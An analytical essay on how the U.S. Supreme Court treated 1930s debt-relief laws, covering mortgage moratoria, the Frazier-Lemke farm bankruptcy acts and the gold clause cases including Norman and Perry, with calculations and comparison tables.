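A 1932 act abolished this rule and let the directors decide how much to set aside. They could use the receipts to make new loans, pay dividends to the remaining members or build up a reserve for future dividends. Suppose an association took in $10,000 a month and a member stood behind $20,000 of earlier requests. The member's turn would come after about four months under the old rule but might never come under the new one.

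A member who had asked to withdraw before the act passed challenged it in *Treigle v. Acme Homestead Association* (1936). The U.S. Supreme Court found that the act was not presented as an emergency measure and that its changes to withdrawal rights were neither temporary nor conditional. The act also changed only how members shared the association's assets, which the Court regarded as a private matter, and did not protect the assets themselves.

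The Court struck down the Louisiana law in large part because it failed the requirement that a relief law serve society, which Hughes had passed over quickly in *Blaisdell*. That requirement is hard to apply, though, because rules that stop a run on savings associations can protect the public as well as the members who stay. Only four years later, in *Veix v. Sixth Ward Building & Loan Association*, the Court upheld New Jersey laws that changed the rights of savings association members.

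### The farm bankruptcy act and its replacement

Congress went further than Minnesota in the Frazier-Lemke Act of June 28, 1934. The act let a bankrupt farmer keep a mortgaged farm and clear the mortgage by paying the farm's appraised value, even if the debt was larger.

A Kentucky farmer named Radford had borrowed $9,000 from the Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank against a farm worth at least $18,000. By late 1934 he owed $9,205.09, and appraisers valued the farm at $4,445. Under the act, the bank could agree to sell him the farm at that price, paid over six years at 1 percent interest. Justice Louis Brandeis calculated that, at a normal interest rate of 6 percent, these payments were worth only 76.6 percent of the appraised value. That comes to about $3,405, or 37 percent of the debt.

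The bank refused, which triggered a five-year halt to foreclosure. Radford stayed on the farm and paid rent, which the court set at $325 for the first year. He could buy the farm for its appraised value at any time in the five years, but he didn't have to. If he chose to buy, the bank could ask for a new appraisal.

A year's interest on the debt at 6 percent was about $552, and taxes, insurance and administration came to about $128. The rent covered less than half of the total, while the Blaisdells' payments had covered about 83 percent of the charges on their house.

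Radford's lawyers argued that the bank lost nothing, because its mortgage was worth no more than the farm. This argument has some force. The bank had offered to buy the farm for the full $9,205.09, but it would have received the money back as repayment of the debt, so the offer does not prove that the appraisal was too low. If the appraisal was right, foreclosure would have given the bank a farm worth $4,445.

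Brandeis answered that a lender's right to keep its security until the borrower repays in full is the essence of a mortgage. He had found no earlier statute or decision that forced a lender to give up the property for less. A lender that can bid at an auction can also take the farm itself and wait for prices to recover, and the act gave that choice to Radford. In all, Brandeis listed five rights that the bank had lost:

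- to keep its lien until the borrower had paid the whole debt;
- to have the farm sold at a public auction;
- to decide when to hold the auction, subject to the court;
- to bid at it;
- to have a receiver manage the farm and collect the rents while the borrower was in default.

In *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the act. It relied on the Fifth Amendment because the Contract Clause does not bind Congress. Brandeis accepted that Congress may release a bankrupt from a personal debt, but wrote that it may not take a lender's existing rights in a particular farm and give them to the borrower without compensation. If the public interest required such a transfer, the government should buy out the mortgages and spread the cost among taxpayers. The Fifth Amendment gave this lender, who had a claim on specific property, much more protection than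 it usually gives people who hold only a promise.

Congress passed a revised act in August 1935, and the Court upheld it without dissent in *Wright v. Vinton Branch* (1937). The new act cut the halt to three years and let the judge end it sooner. The lender kept its lien and could insist on a public auction and bid there, but it still had to wait while the farmer held the farm. Brandeis, who also wrote this opinion, explained that *Radford* had condemned the combined effect of the first act and had not held that the loss of any single right was enough to invalidate it.

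The table sets these laws beside Minnesota's, together with a New York moratorium that reached the Court in 1945.

| Case | Time limit | Payment during the delay | Did the debt survive? | Supervision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blaisdell* (1934) | Up to 2 years | Full rental value | Yes | Judge set the length and the rent and could change both | Upheld |
| *Thomas* (1934) | None | None | Yes, but the lender could not touch the insurance money | None | Struck down |
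| *Kavanaugh* (1935) | At least 6½ years per default | None | Yes | No check on the owner's need | Struck down |
| *Radford* (1935) | 5 years | Rent, covering under half the charges | Secured only up to the appraised value | Judge set the rent but could not end the delay early if the farmer complied | Struck down |
| *Treigle* (1936) | None | None guaranteed | Yes, with no fixed share of receipts to pay it | Directors decided | Struck down |
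| *Vinton Branch* (1937) | 3 years | Rent | Secured up to the farm's value, which an auction could test | Judge could end the delay early | Upheld |
| *Hahn* (1945) | 1 or 2 years at a time, from 1933 | Interest, taxes, insurance and later some principal | Yes | Legislature reviewed the terms | Upheld |

Under all three laws that the Court upheld, the borrower made regular payments and the lender could still rely on the full value of the property for repayment. Radford paid rent too, but he could take the farm away from the bank without an auction. The time limits are a poorer guide to how the Court ruled, since New York's moratorium lasted longer than any delay the Court struck down.

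### When the emergency is over

The rule that an emergency law cannot outlast its emergency came from *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a sequel to *Block v. Hirsh*. Congress passed the Washington rent law in 1919 because of a wartime housing shortage, later extended it, and in 1922 declared that the emergency still existed. When a city commission cut rents in a large apartment building that year, the owners argued that the shortage was over.

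Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed that a law that depends on an emergency can stop operating once the emergency ends, even if it was valid when passed. He said courts should respect a legislature's declaration of an emergency but need not accept an obvious mistake. The Court sent the case back for a judge to hear evidence about housing in Washington at the time of the order.

This rule gives a creditor a way to end a moratorium that the legislature keeps renewing, if judges will weigh the evidence themselves. It does not save a law that was too broad when enacted. Radford's lawyers argued that *Chastleton* would end his five-year stay of foreclosure early if the farm crisis passed. Brandeis replied that Congress had not tied the five years to the national emergency. Because farmers could apply until March 1938, the first Frazier-Lemke Act could have blocked some foreclosures until 1943.

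New York's moratorium was a harder test of the rule. In 1933 the state suspended foreclosure for unpaid principal on mortgages signed before July 1932, as long as borrowers kept paying their interest, taxes and insurance. The suspension was meant to last one year, but the legislature kept renewing it. In 1944 a savings bank sued to foreclose on a New York City property whose principal had been due since 1924. The owners had met all the moratorium's conditions.

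The bank presented evidence that the emergency was over, including higher payrolls, larger bank deposits, rising property prices and plenty of money for new mortgages. According to an opinion in *East New York Savings Bank v. Hahn*, the borrowers offered no proof in reply. The state courts still ruled for the borrowers, with one judge on the New York Court of Appeals dissenting.

In *East New York Savings Bank v. Hahn* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that weighing such evidence was a job for the legislature. He praised the care New York had taken. Committees had studied the mortgage market in detail before recommending renewal, and the legislature had gradually required borrowers to repay more of the principal each year, from 1 percent starting in July 1942 to 2 percent in 1944 and 3 percent in 1945. Even at 3 percent, a borrower would need more than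 33 years to repay a loan.

Frankfurter also accepted a new reason for the moratorium. A 1942 report had warned that after more than eight years without normal foreclosures, ending the law suddenly might cause a worse crisis than the one it was meant to relieve. The danger was probably real, but it came partly from the moratorium. The longer a state suspends foreclosures, the more overdue loans build up and the riskier it becomes to stop. If courts accept this reason, a temporary law can create the grounds for its own renewal, unless the legislature also reduces the backlog. New York's rising repayments did reduce it, though very slowly.

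The bank had relied heavily on *Chastleton*. Frankfurter answered that the differences between the cases were "too glaring to require exposition" and did not name any. The most plausible difference is that New York had a record of studying and adjusting its moratorium. But Congress had also reconsidered its rent law and declared that the emergency continued, and in 1924 the justices had still wanted evidence. *Hahn* did not overrule *Chastleton*, but it left creditors little chance of using it against a legislature that had studied whether relief was still needed.

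When the Court ruled in November 1945, New York's moratorium had lasted twelve years and the legislature had just renewed it again. Holders of the Arkansas bonds had won their case over a wait about half as long, but they were receiving nothing, while the New York bank received its interest throughout.

### Whether *Blaisdell* emptied the clause

The four rulings show that the Contract Clause still had some force after *Blaisdell*, contrary to the strongest version of the charge. Most challengers still lost. The Federalist Society essay counts twenty Contract Clause cases from *Thomas* through 1937, and the Court struck down the state's law in five of them.

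The rulings are less informative about the kind of law that Sutherland had objected to. The Arkansas exemption would have been struck down under the 1921 precedent. The bondholders in *Kavanaugh* had a stronger case than the creditors who had won in *Bronson* and *Barnitz*, because they faced a longer delay and, like those creditors, received no rent. *Radford* did not rest on the Contract Clause. These laws would very probably have failed before 1934 too, so the justices could strike them down without putting any new limit on *Blaisdell*. Their decisions did show that the majority had meant what Hughes said about repudiation. A law that made borrowers pay for the delay was much more likely to survive, and Sutherland had wanted the clause to bar those laws as well.

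The Court also let states change remedies permanently if lenders could still collect everything they were owed. When few people had money to bid, a lender owed $5,000 could buy the borrower's $6,000 house at auction for $3,000, credit only that amount toward the debt, and sue for the other $2,000, ending up with $8,000 in value. North Carolina let borrowers in this position show what the property was worth, and the Court upheld the law in *Richmond Mortgage & Loan Corp. v. Wachovia Bank* (1937). According to the Federalist Society essay, Justice Owen Roberts reasoned that the law limited lenders to what they had contracted for, which was payment in full. That is a reasonable reading of a loan agreement, and it does not depend on an emergency.

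The essay blames *Hahn* for removing the limits that *Thomas* had placed on *Blaisdell*, and notes that Frankfurter never mentioned *Thomas*. It is right about the time limit, because after *Hahn* a state could extend a moratorium for reasons that had not existed when it began. But Frankfurter did distinguish *Kavanaugh*, saying that New York had not shown Arkansas's "studied indifference" to lenders. So a legislature that cut off a lender's interest as well as its principal would still have had to explain why *Kavanaugh* did not apply.

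## How Congress voided gold clauses and why private creditors lost

Minnesota and New York made mortgage lenders wait but left them entitled to the whole debt. Congress's Joint Resolution of June 5, 1933, permanently reduced the amount that creditors with gold clauses could collect, without changing when payment was due. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the resolution as applied to private contracts. The same four justices dissented as in *Blaisdell*.

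### The measures of 1933 and 1934

By early 1933 Americans were withdrawing gold from banks to hoard it, and foreign investors who feared a devaluation were moving gold out of the country. According to Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, by March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could no longer keep its promise to exchange currency for gold. Over the next eleven months the government stopped paying out gold, collected the public's gold and cut the dollar's gold content.

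| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| March 6, 1933 | President Roosevelt closed the banks until March 9, and the Treasury stopped paying gold without a license. |
| March 9 | Congress gave the president control over gold exports and hoarding, and let the Treasury require people to exchange their gold for other money. |
| April 5 | Roosevelt ordered people to deliver their gold coin, bullion and gold certificates to banks by May 1, with some exceptions. |
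| May 12 | Congress authorized the president to cut the gold content of the dollar by up to half. |
| June 5 | Congress passed the Joint Resolution against gold clauses. |
| January 30, 1934 | In the Gold Reserve Act, Congress required any new gold dollar to weigh at most 60 percent of the old one. |
| January 31 | Roosevelt cut the gold dollar from 25.8 grains to 15 5/21 grains, in metal that was nine-tenths gold. |

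Congress had a practical reason to act on gold clauses before the devaluation, because a lighter dollar would otherwise have increased the number of dollars debtors owed under them. The May 12 act had already made all US currency legal tender (money that a creditor must accept) for every debt. But the Senate's banking committee thought the act's wording left doubt about debts with gold clauses, and the resolution removed that doubt.

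### What the resolution changed

The resolution covered any contract term that gave a creditor the right to payment in gold, in a particular kind of US coin or currency, or in an amount of US money measured by either. It declared these terms against public policy and banned them from new contracts. It also let a debtor settle any obligation, old or new, that was payable in US money by paying "dollar for dollar" in whatever was legal tender on the day of payment.

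The rest of the contract survived. The debtor still owed the stated principal and interest on the stated dates, and the creditor kept any mortgage that secured them. But the resolution had no expiry date and offered no compensation. It also did not require debtors to show need, so a prosperous company got the same relief as a failing one. The resolution also covered the federal government's own bonds, which the Court considered separately in *Perry v. United States*.

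The resolution took away the creditor's right to demand extra paper money, but it set no penalty for a debtor who chose to pay it. The Baltimore and Ohio Railroad nevertheless told the court that the law had prevented it from paying more than the face amount.

### Norman's coupon

On February 1, 1930, the railroad issued a $1,000 bond, due in 1960, at 4.5 percent interest. It promised to pay in gold coin equal to the standard of that date. Norman held the coupon for six months' interest of $22.50, payable on February 1, 1934. The government had reduced the dollar's gold content the day before, so he demanded $38.10. The New York courts awarded him $22.50.

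His figure follows from the price of gold. A troy ounce is 480 grains. The old dollar contained 23.22 grains of pure gold (nine-tenths of 25.8), so an ounce was worth 480 ÷ 23.22, or $20.67. The new dollar contained about 13.71 grains, so an ounce became worth $35.

- The new price divided by the old is 35 ÷ 20.67, or about 1.693.
- The gold value of the coupon in new dollars was $22.50 × 1.693, or $38.10.
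- The share that Norman received was 22.50 ÷ 38.10, or about 59 percent.

The White House (1934) gave the same ratio on the day of the devaluation, putting the new dollar at 59.06 percent of the old one's weight. Norman lost $15.60 on this coupon. If the clause had remained in force and gold had stayed at $35 an ounce, the railroad would have owed $1,693 on the bond's principal in 1960 instead of $1,000.

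Although Norman lost in gold terms, his $22.50 still bought more in February 1934 than it had in 1926. Prices had fallen steeply from September 1929 to March 1933, and Federal Reserve History's price series did not return to its 1926 level until 1944. But the railroad had promised in the clause to pay gold value, whatever happened to other prices.

The Court decided a second dispute in the same opinion. The St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway had issued gold bonds in 1903 that came due on May 1, 1933, five weeks before the resolution. By then the Missouri Pacific Railroad owned the line and was in bankruptcy proceedings. The bondholders' trustees asked for gold value. The United States and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, were also creditors of the railroad and opposed them. The trial judge allowed $1,000 a bond.

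Courts defer to Congress over private contracts partly because they assume the government has no stake in them. Here it did, because a larger claim for the bondholders could leave less for everyone else, including the government. Hughes did not discuss this.

### The Legal Tender Cases

The creditors had to overcome a precedent about Civil War paper money. Congress had made greenbacks legal tender for private debts, including debts taken on before the notes existed. In 1870 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not do this for the earlier debts, but it reversed itself in the *Legal Tender Cases* (1871).

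One of the disputes was over land that Parker had agreed to sell to Davis for a fixed sum before Congress authorized the greenbacks. Davis later paid the price into court in greenbacks, and Parker refused to hand over the deed because he wanted coin. A Massachusetts court ordered him to accept the notes, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

Justice William Strong wrote for the majority that a person who promises money owes whatever the law treats as money on the day of payment, even if the creditor expected coin, as Parker may have. His best example was an act of 1834 that cut the dollar's gold content by about 6 percent. A creditor who was owed $1,000 on July 31 of that year had to accept 6 percent less gold the next day, and nobody had called this a taking of property. Strong added that the Fifth Amendment's rule on compensation covers direct seizures of property, but not the indirect losses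 that follow from a tariff, an embargo or a war, even if they make a contract worthless.

Strong limited his argument to promises of money in general and did not address promises of a particular kind of money. The Court had enforced a gold clause in *Bronson v. Rodes* (1869), a different case from *Bronson v. Kinzie*. It enforced a similar promise soon after the *Legal Tender Cases*. It reasoned that gold dollars and paper dollars were both lawful, so people could choose between them. A debtor could pay an ordinary debt in greenbacks but had to pay in gold if the contract promised it.

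Justice Joseph Bradley argued in a separate opinion in 1871 that Congress could override gold clauses. Otherwise, he reasoned, the power to make paper legal tender would be worthless, because creditors could escape it by adding a word or two to every contract. Congress did not pass a law that tested his view until 1933.

### The Mottleys' free passes

Hughes took another precedent from railroad law. In September 1871 a train collision in Kentucky injured E. L. Mottley and his wife Annie. They gave up their claims against the Louisville & Nashville Railroad, and in return the company promised them free passes every year for as long as either of them lived.

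The railroad kept its promise for decades. Then in 1906 Congress banned free interstate passes, except for certain groups, and required railroads to charge their published fares. Railroads that broke the ban and passengers who used the passes faced penalties of $100 to $2,000. The railroad stopped issuing the Mottleys' passes. They sued, and the Kentucky courts ordered the railroad to resume.

In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co. v. Mottley* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroad. Justice John Marshall Harlan read the law as requiring every passenger to pay in cash. The Mottleys had paid by giving up a legal claim, and Congress had made no exception for old agreements. Harlan reasoned that the 1871 agreement had always been subject to the possibility that Congress would use its power over interstate commerce to make it unenforceable. Otherwise, people could defeat a law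 in advance by signing contracts that conflicted with it.

The Mottleys had fully performed their side of the bargain 35 years before Congress acted. Harlan accepted that the result might be a great hardship for them, and he left open whether they could recover the rights they had held just after the collision.

The Court later gave a clearer answer to a promisee in a similar position. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. Gray* (1916), a railroad had agreed before the 1906 act to pay for services with transportation. The Court would not order the railroad to provide the travel, but it did require the railroad to pay, in money, the balance owed for services the other party had fully performed before the act. This remedy was consistent with the statute because Congress had objected only to payment in travel. It would not have helped Norman, since Congress objected to the amount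 of money he sought.

### How Hughes reached his decision

Hughes first considered what the clause meant. The Baltimore and Ohio argued that it had promised only gold coins, so if coins were unobtainable, the holder could not demand their value in other money. The government argued that the parties had never imagined that gold coin would become illegal, so that part of the promise no longer applied and only a promise of $1,000 remained. The bondholders pointed to the words about the standard of weight and fineness, which made sense only if the parties had foreseen a lighter gold dollar and wanted protection against it.

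Hughes accepted the bondholders' reading but held that the clause promised money rather than gold as a commodity. The distinction mattered because Strong had written in 1871 that Congress cannot let someone who owes a quantity of grain settle the debt with a smaller quantity. Congress had power over contracts for money, while contracts for goods were a matter for the states. In *Bronson v. Rodes* the Court had compared a promise of gold coin to a promise of bullion, which would have helped the creditors, but Hughes dismissed the comparison as unnecessary to that decision.

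The bondholders largely won the argument about what the clause meant, but they still lost because the better the clause protected them from a devaluation, the more it hindered one.

Hughes then derived Congress's power over the currency from several constitutional powers taken together, including the powers to tax, borrow, regulate commerce, and coin money and regulate its value. The Constitution had taken the power over money away from the states so that the whole country would have one currency of uniform value.

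The creditors accepted much of this but argued that an express promise of gold gave them a property right that ordinary creditors lacked. Hughes replied that people cannot use contracts to put their dealings beyond the reach of a constitutional power, so a contract about something Congress controls has "a congenital infirmity" from the day the parties sign it. He relied on *Mottley* and on cases in which federal regulators had changed freight rates that shippers and railroads had already agreed on. He had made a similar argument in *Blaisdell*, where he treated the state's reserved power as an unwritten term of every mortgage.

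Hughes wrote that Congress may also void a contract expressly. This answered a possible objection from the creditors that the greenback laws had hurt lenders only as a side effect, whereas the resolution was aimed at their contracts. He cited the case of a railroad worker who had joined his employer's relief fund under a 1905 contract, which said that members who accepted benefits gave up the right to sue. In 1908 Congress made railroads liable for injuries to their workers and voided any contract meant to avoid that liability. The Court had applied the new law to the 1905 contract and let the worker sue.

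The remaining question was whether gold clauses interfered with monetary policy. Hughes said that this depended on economic facts, which Congress was entitled to judge. A court could ask only whether Congress had acted arbitrarily, with no reasonable connection between the law and a legitimate purpose. If there was such a connection, Congress had the final word on how necessary the law was.

Hughes gave great weight to the volume of debt. The lawyers had submitted estimates that at least $75 billion of obligations had gold clauses, with annual interest of $3 billion to $4 billion. Creditors who could insist on gold coin would have drained the Treasury's gold and encouraged the hoarding that Congress was trying to stop. If they could instead insist on the gold's value in paper money, the $75 billion would have become about $127 billion at the new gold price.

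That second possibility worried Hughes because the debtors' income would not have grown to match. Cities, railroads and utilities collected their taxes, fares and charges in the new dollars. Suppose a railroad took in $1 million a year and owed $300,000 of it in interest. Under the gold clause its interest would have risen to about $508,000, and it would have had to pay the extra $208,000 out of the same $1 million. Hughes thought this would obviously disrupt the economy.

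The argument depends on prices rising more slowly than gold. If fares and taxes had gone up by 69 percent at once, debtors could easily have paid the gold value. Prices did rise after March 1933, but they remained below their 1926 level for another decade, so Hughes was right that the burden would have been heavy. A creditor could reply that the railroad had agreed to bear this risk. That is a good answer for a single railroad, but it is weaker when much of the economy has made the same bad bargain, because the failure of so many debtors would hurt people who had signed nothing.

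### Norman's objections

Norman's lawyer, Emanuel Redfield, pointed out that his client did not need gold and would have accepted $38.10 in paper money, which would have taken nothing from the Treasury. Redfield argued that nobody would have thought the contract interfered with the currency if the parties had measured the debt by the price of wheat. Congress also has power over weights and measures, but it surely could not let a seller who owed a bushel of wheat deliver half a bushel.

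This objection defeats the hoarding concern, at least for a claim like Norman's. Hughes's remaining grounds were the burden on debtors and Congress's wish for a uniform currency, in which every dollar of debt is worth the same. Both are reasonable grounds for a law. But the first is close to an ordinary argument for debt relief, and Hughes did not explain how far it would extend. Redfield warned that the same power could reach any financial transaction, including wages.

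He also objected to the weight Congress had put on the volume of debt. If only a million dollars of gold-clause debt had existed, he said, Congress would have left it alone. The House committee that recommended the resolution had likewise written that a small number of such contracts would be "a matter of no particular consequence." On this reasoning, a creditor's protection gets weaker as more people bargain for it. Norman's clause did no more harm than a rare one would have, and Norman lost it because almost everyone else had one too. A law against a rare clause would be harder to justify under Hughes's test, though the test is so lenient that Congress might still win.

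Redfield relied on earlier cases about emergency laws. He cited *Blaisdell* to argue that an emergency cannot create a power, and *Chastleton* and *Thomas* to argue that a law based on an emergency needs a time limit, which the resolution lacked. Hughes did not directly answer the point about a time limit, because his decision did not rest on an emergency. Congress had said in the resolution's preamble that the emergency had "disclosed" a conflict between gold clauses and its power over money, and that conflict would remain after the Depression ended. The railroad's lawyers had likewise defended the resolution as a way both to meet the emergency and to prevent another one.

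A stronger objection was Redfield's argument that if the nation needed Norman's $15.60 for a better monetary system, it should pay him for it. Hughes relied on the *Legal Tender Cases*, in which the Court had found no taking. But Strong had said there that the Fifth Amendment covers only direct seizures, not the indirect effects of a law, and the resolution cancelled the clause directly. Hughes had shown that Congress may expressly void a contract, but not that it may always do so without paying. The government can build a road across someone's land, for example, but it still has to pay for the land.

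Later in 1935 the justices who had ruled against Norman joined Brandeis's opinion in *Radford*, which protected a bank's mortgage rights from a federal law because Congress had provided no compensation. The two decisions are compatible if one accepts the Court's premise, set out by Hughes, that everyone who deals in money does so subject to Congress's power to redefine it. Norman had a claim to an amount of money, while Radford's bank had a claim on a particular farm. A creditor who rejects that premise will find it hard to see why a lien deserved compensation and a gold clause did not.

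### McReynolds's dissent

Justice James McReynolds wrote a single dissent for all the disputes in the *Gold Clause Cases*. The dissenters did not challenge Congress's power to adopt a proper monetary policy, and they did not address whether the president could set the dollar's weight. They argued that the resolution's purpose was to destroy contract rights, which was not a legitimate end, and that it was not really a monetary measure.

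McReynolds drew this conclusion partly from the order of events. After May 12, 1933, the president could already devalue the dollar. Devaluation would have reduced the real burden of ordinary debts but not of debts with gold clauses, because debtors would have owed more dollars on those. To reduce the burden of all debts, Congress first had to void the clauses. The senator who proposed the devaluation power had told his colleagues that it might transfer almost $200 billion from bank depositors, bondholders and other investors to everyone else.

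McReynolds also doubted Congress's claim, in the resolution's title, to "assure uniform value" to the currency. In June 1933 the legal standard was still the gold dollar of 25.8 grains, and paper money was trading well below it. The resolution neither restored paper to that standard nor set a new one.

He thought the older cases gave the majority little support. The greenbacks were wartime promises to pay real dollars later, and the government resumed paying coin for them in 1879. In 1834 Congress reduced the gold in the dollar by 6 percent to bring its legal value back into line with silver, without meaning to harm creditors. Roosevelt's cut was almost seven times as large and was intended to reduce what debtors owed.

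McReynolds saw nothing to stop Congress from cutting the dollar to one grain if it could cut it to 15 5/21 grains. At one grain, a creditor would receive less than 4 percent of the gold promised. He also argued that Congress owed the creditors payment if it had destroyed the clauses for the public's benefit, and that the Due Process Clause forbade the law altogether if it had destroyed them for the benefit of private debtors.

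Hughes and McReynolds agreed that the clauses would have weakened the effect of a devaluation, and that Congress had removed them for that reason. They disagreed about whether reducing the value of existing debts is part of regulating the value of money. Hughes has the stronger argument, because any devaluation reduces the value of debts payable in plain dollars, and Strong had approved that result in 1871. It would be odd if Congress could do this to all creditors except those who had anticipated a devaluation.

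McReynolds is more persuasive on compensation, for the reason already given, and on limits. Congress had required by statute that the new dollar weigh between 50 and 60 percent of the old one, but Hughes did not say that the Constitution required any particular minimum. A creditor who wanted to challenge a one-grain dollar would have to show that Congress had acted arbitrarily.

McReynolds was also right that the government had encouraged people to rely on these clauses by putting them in its own bonds for years. A careful investor who bought the Baltimore and Ohio bond in 1930 would have known that the Court had enforced gold clauses after the Civil War. But the same investor could also have learned from Bradley's opinion and *Mottley* that a ban was possible.

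### How the ruling differs from Blaisdell

Hughes wrote both majority opinions, a little over a year apart, but he tested the two laws by very different standards.

| | *Blaisdell* | *Norman* |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Minnesota | Congress |
| Constitutional limit | Contract Clause | Fifth Amendment |
| What the creditor lost | The house, for two years | About 41 percent of the promised gold value |
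| Duration | Until May 1, 1935 at the latest | Permanent |
| Payment for the loss | $40 a month | None |
| Who got relief | Borrowers who applied to a judge | Every debtor with a gold clause |
| Need for an emergency | Essential | None |

The resolution would have failed most of the requirements that Hughes had set for Minnesota, beginning with his rule against repudiating debts. It survived partly because the Contract Clause binds only the states, and partly because Congress's power to regulate the currency does not depend on an emergency. A state may delay the payment of lawful debts only in unusual conditions, so a creditor can try to show that those conditions have passed. A bondholder challenging the resolution would have had no better case after prosperity returned than in 1935.

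### Foreign currency clauses

Some lenders had also asked for the right to be paid in foreign currency. In 1912 the St. Louis Southwestern Railway sold $1,000 bonds in the United States that let the holder collect either $1,000 in gold coin in New York or, in Europe, 2,490 Dutch guilders or a fixed amount of British, German or French money. When the railroad went into bankruptcy, holders of $21,638,000 of these bonds chose guilders. Because the dollar had fallen against the guilder, their claim came to $37,335,525, or about $1,725 a bond.

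The lower courts disagreed about whether the resolution applied. In *Guaranty Trust Co. v. Henwood* (1939), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that it did, so the bondholders could claim only the face amount. He reasoned that the railroad owed a single debt, which the holder could collect in any one of five currencies. Since dollars were one of them, the debt was "payable in money of the United States," as the resolution required. The option to choose guilders also had the same purpose as a gold clause, and the Senate committee had said it wanted to close loopholes. Black cited *Norman* to reject the Fifth Amendment claim and added that private contracts cannot create rights that limit a power of Congress.

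Justice Harlan Stone dissented for four justices, including Hughes and McReynolds, who had been on opposite sides in 1935. They thought the majority had misread the resolution, but they did not argue that Congress lacked the power to ban such clauses. Stone pointed out that the promise of guilders had nothing to do with gold. He argued that if a contract let the holder choose between gold dollars and a cargo of sugar, Black's reading would force the holder to take paper dollars instead of the sugar. Black answered that the railroad had promised the guilders as money, not goods, since it had also promised to pay interest in them.

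Stone also noted that Congress had done nothing for Americans whose debts were payable only in foreign currency. Those debtors had to buy the currency with devalued dollars and bear the loss. Oddly, a lender who had bargained in 1912 for a choice of guilders or gold dollars had to accept paper dollars, even though one who had insisted on guilders alone could still collect them.

### The end of the ban on new clauses

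The official gold price stayed at $35 until 1971, according to an editor's note to Roosevelt's *Presidential Proclamation (no. 2072)*. Congress ended the ban on gold clauses in October 1977, but only for new obligations. Under the U.S. Code's *Gold clauses and consent to sue*, a debtor can still settle a gold-clause obligation dollar for dollar if it was issued on or before October 27, 1977.

A landlord tested the cutoff with a lease that raised the rent in proportion to any official devaluation of the dollar. In *Rudolph v. Steinhardt* (1983), a federal appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Goldberg, that this was a gold clause and void. The parties had signed the lease before 1977, so the landlord could not enforce the clause even for rent that came due after the law changed.

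It was unclear whether a tenant who took over an old lease after 1977 was bound by its gold clause. In 1996 Congress provided that the clause would stay void unless all parties specifically agreed to include one in the new agreement. Congress repealed that provision a year later, and the current statute has no express rule for such transfers.

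## Why holders of government gold bonds won the principle and recovered nothing

The Joint Resolution also cancelled the gold clauses in federal bonds, which released the government from its own promise. In *Perry v. United States*, decided on the same day as *Norman*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to cancel them, but that the bondholder had shown no loss and so could recover nothing. Eight justices agreed that the government's promise was binding, but only the four dissenters among them would have made the government pay.

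### Perry's Liberty bond

Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty bond from 1918, one of those the government sold to the public to pay for the First World War. It promised principal and interest "in United States gold coin of the present standard of value." The Treasury called the bond for redemption on April 15, 1934, ten weeks after the devaluation. In May Perry asked for 10,000 gold dollars of the old weight. When the Treasury refused, he asked for the same weight of gold or its value in currency. Ten thousand old dollars weighed 258,000 grains. At 15 5/21 grains to the new dollar, that much gold was worth $16,931.25.

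The Treasury offered Perry $10,000, the face amount of his bond. He sued in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the United States, and that court asked the Supreme Court whether the government owed him more.

The government still had about $12 billion of gold-clause debt outstanding. Paying the gold value of the principal alone would have cost it roughly $8.3 billion more. The whole public debt was then about $28.5 billion.

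### Why Congress could not cancel its own promise

The government argued that a promise made by the Congress of 1917, which had authorized the bonds, could not prevent the Congress of 1933 from ending gold clauses if regulating the currency required it.

Chief Justice Hughes replied that if this argument were right, Congress could cancel the amount owed as well as the term about gold, and a lender to the United States would have only "an illusory pledge." The Constitution lets Congress borrow money "on the credit of the United States", and Hughes reasoned that this credit means nothing unless the promise binds the government. He also cited the Fourteenth Amendment, which says that the validity of the public debt "shall not be questioned." The year before, the Court had refused to let Congress save money by cancelling war risk insurance policies that the government had issued.

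Hughes distinguished *Norman* because private parties make their contracts subject to Congress's powers, whereas Congress had used one of its own powers to make the promise in the government's bonds. Twelve billion dollars of federal gold clauses would have hindered a devaluation in the same way as private ones, so the distinction does not depend on how much harm the clauses did. A better reason for treating the cases differently is that Congress was the debtor, so judges could not treat it as neutral.

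Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and Congress has no duty to give it. Hughes added that this immunity was a matter of procedure, and that a debt no court can enforce remains binding "upon the conscience of the sovereign."

### Why Perry had no damages

Having decided that the promise was binding, Hughes treated the amount Perry could recover as a separate question. He reasoned as follows:

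1. Perry was suing for breach of contract, so he could recover only what the breach had cost him. The Court of Claims had no authority to award nominal damages, the token sum that a court may give someone whose rights were violated without loss. Unless Perry could show an actual loss, he had no case.
2. The lighter gold dollar did not by itself prove a loss. A court had to look at economic conditions when the Treasury offered the $10,000.
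3. By then Congress had taken gold coin out of circulation, and people could export gold or deal in foreign exchange only under license and for limited purposes. Congress could lawfully impose those controls under its power over money.
4. A person with a promise of gold coin could not be better off than a person with the coin itself, who had to obey the same controls.
5. The "equivalent" of the promised coin was therefore what it would have been worth to Perry for lawful uses. Within the United States all forms of money circulated at the same value, so the test was what his dollars could buy at home.
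6. Perry had not tried to show that $10,000 bought less than it should have. Paying him $16,931.25 would be "an unjustified enrichment."

On world markets the gold in Perry's 10,000 old dollars, about 484 ounces, was worth $16,931.25 at $35 an ounce. In an American shop, the same coins would have counted as $10,000. Congress had barred Perry from the world market, so Hughes used the domestic value. Creditors had enforced gold clauses in Civil War cases, but Hughes set those cases aside because gold coin was still in circulation then and creditors could use it freely.

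A promise can be binding and still bring its holder no extra money if the law that breaks it also determines how a court measures the loss. Suppose a city sells a resident a permanent parking space and later bans cars. By Hughes's method, the resident has lost nothing, because nobody may park there anyway. The ban may be lawful, as the Court found the gold controls were, but it also lets the city break its own promise without paying damages.

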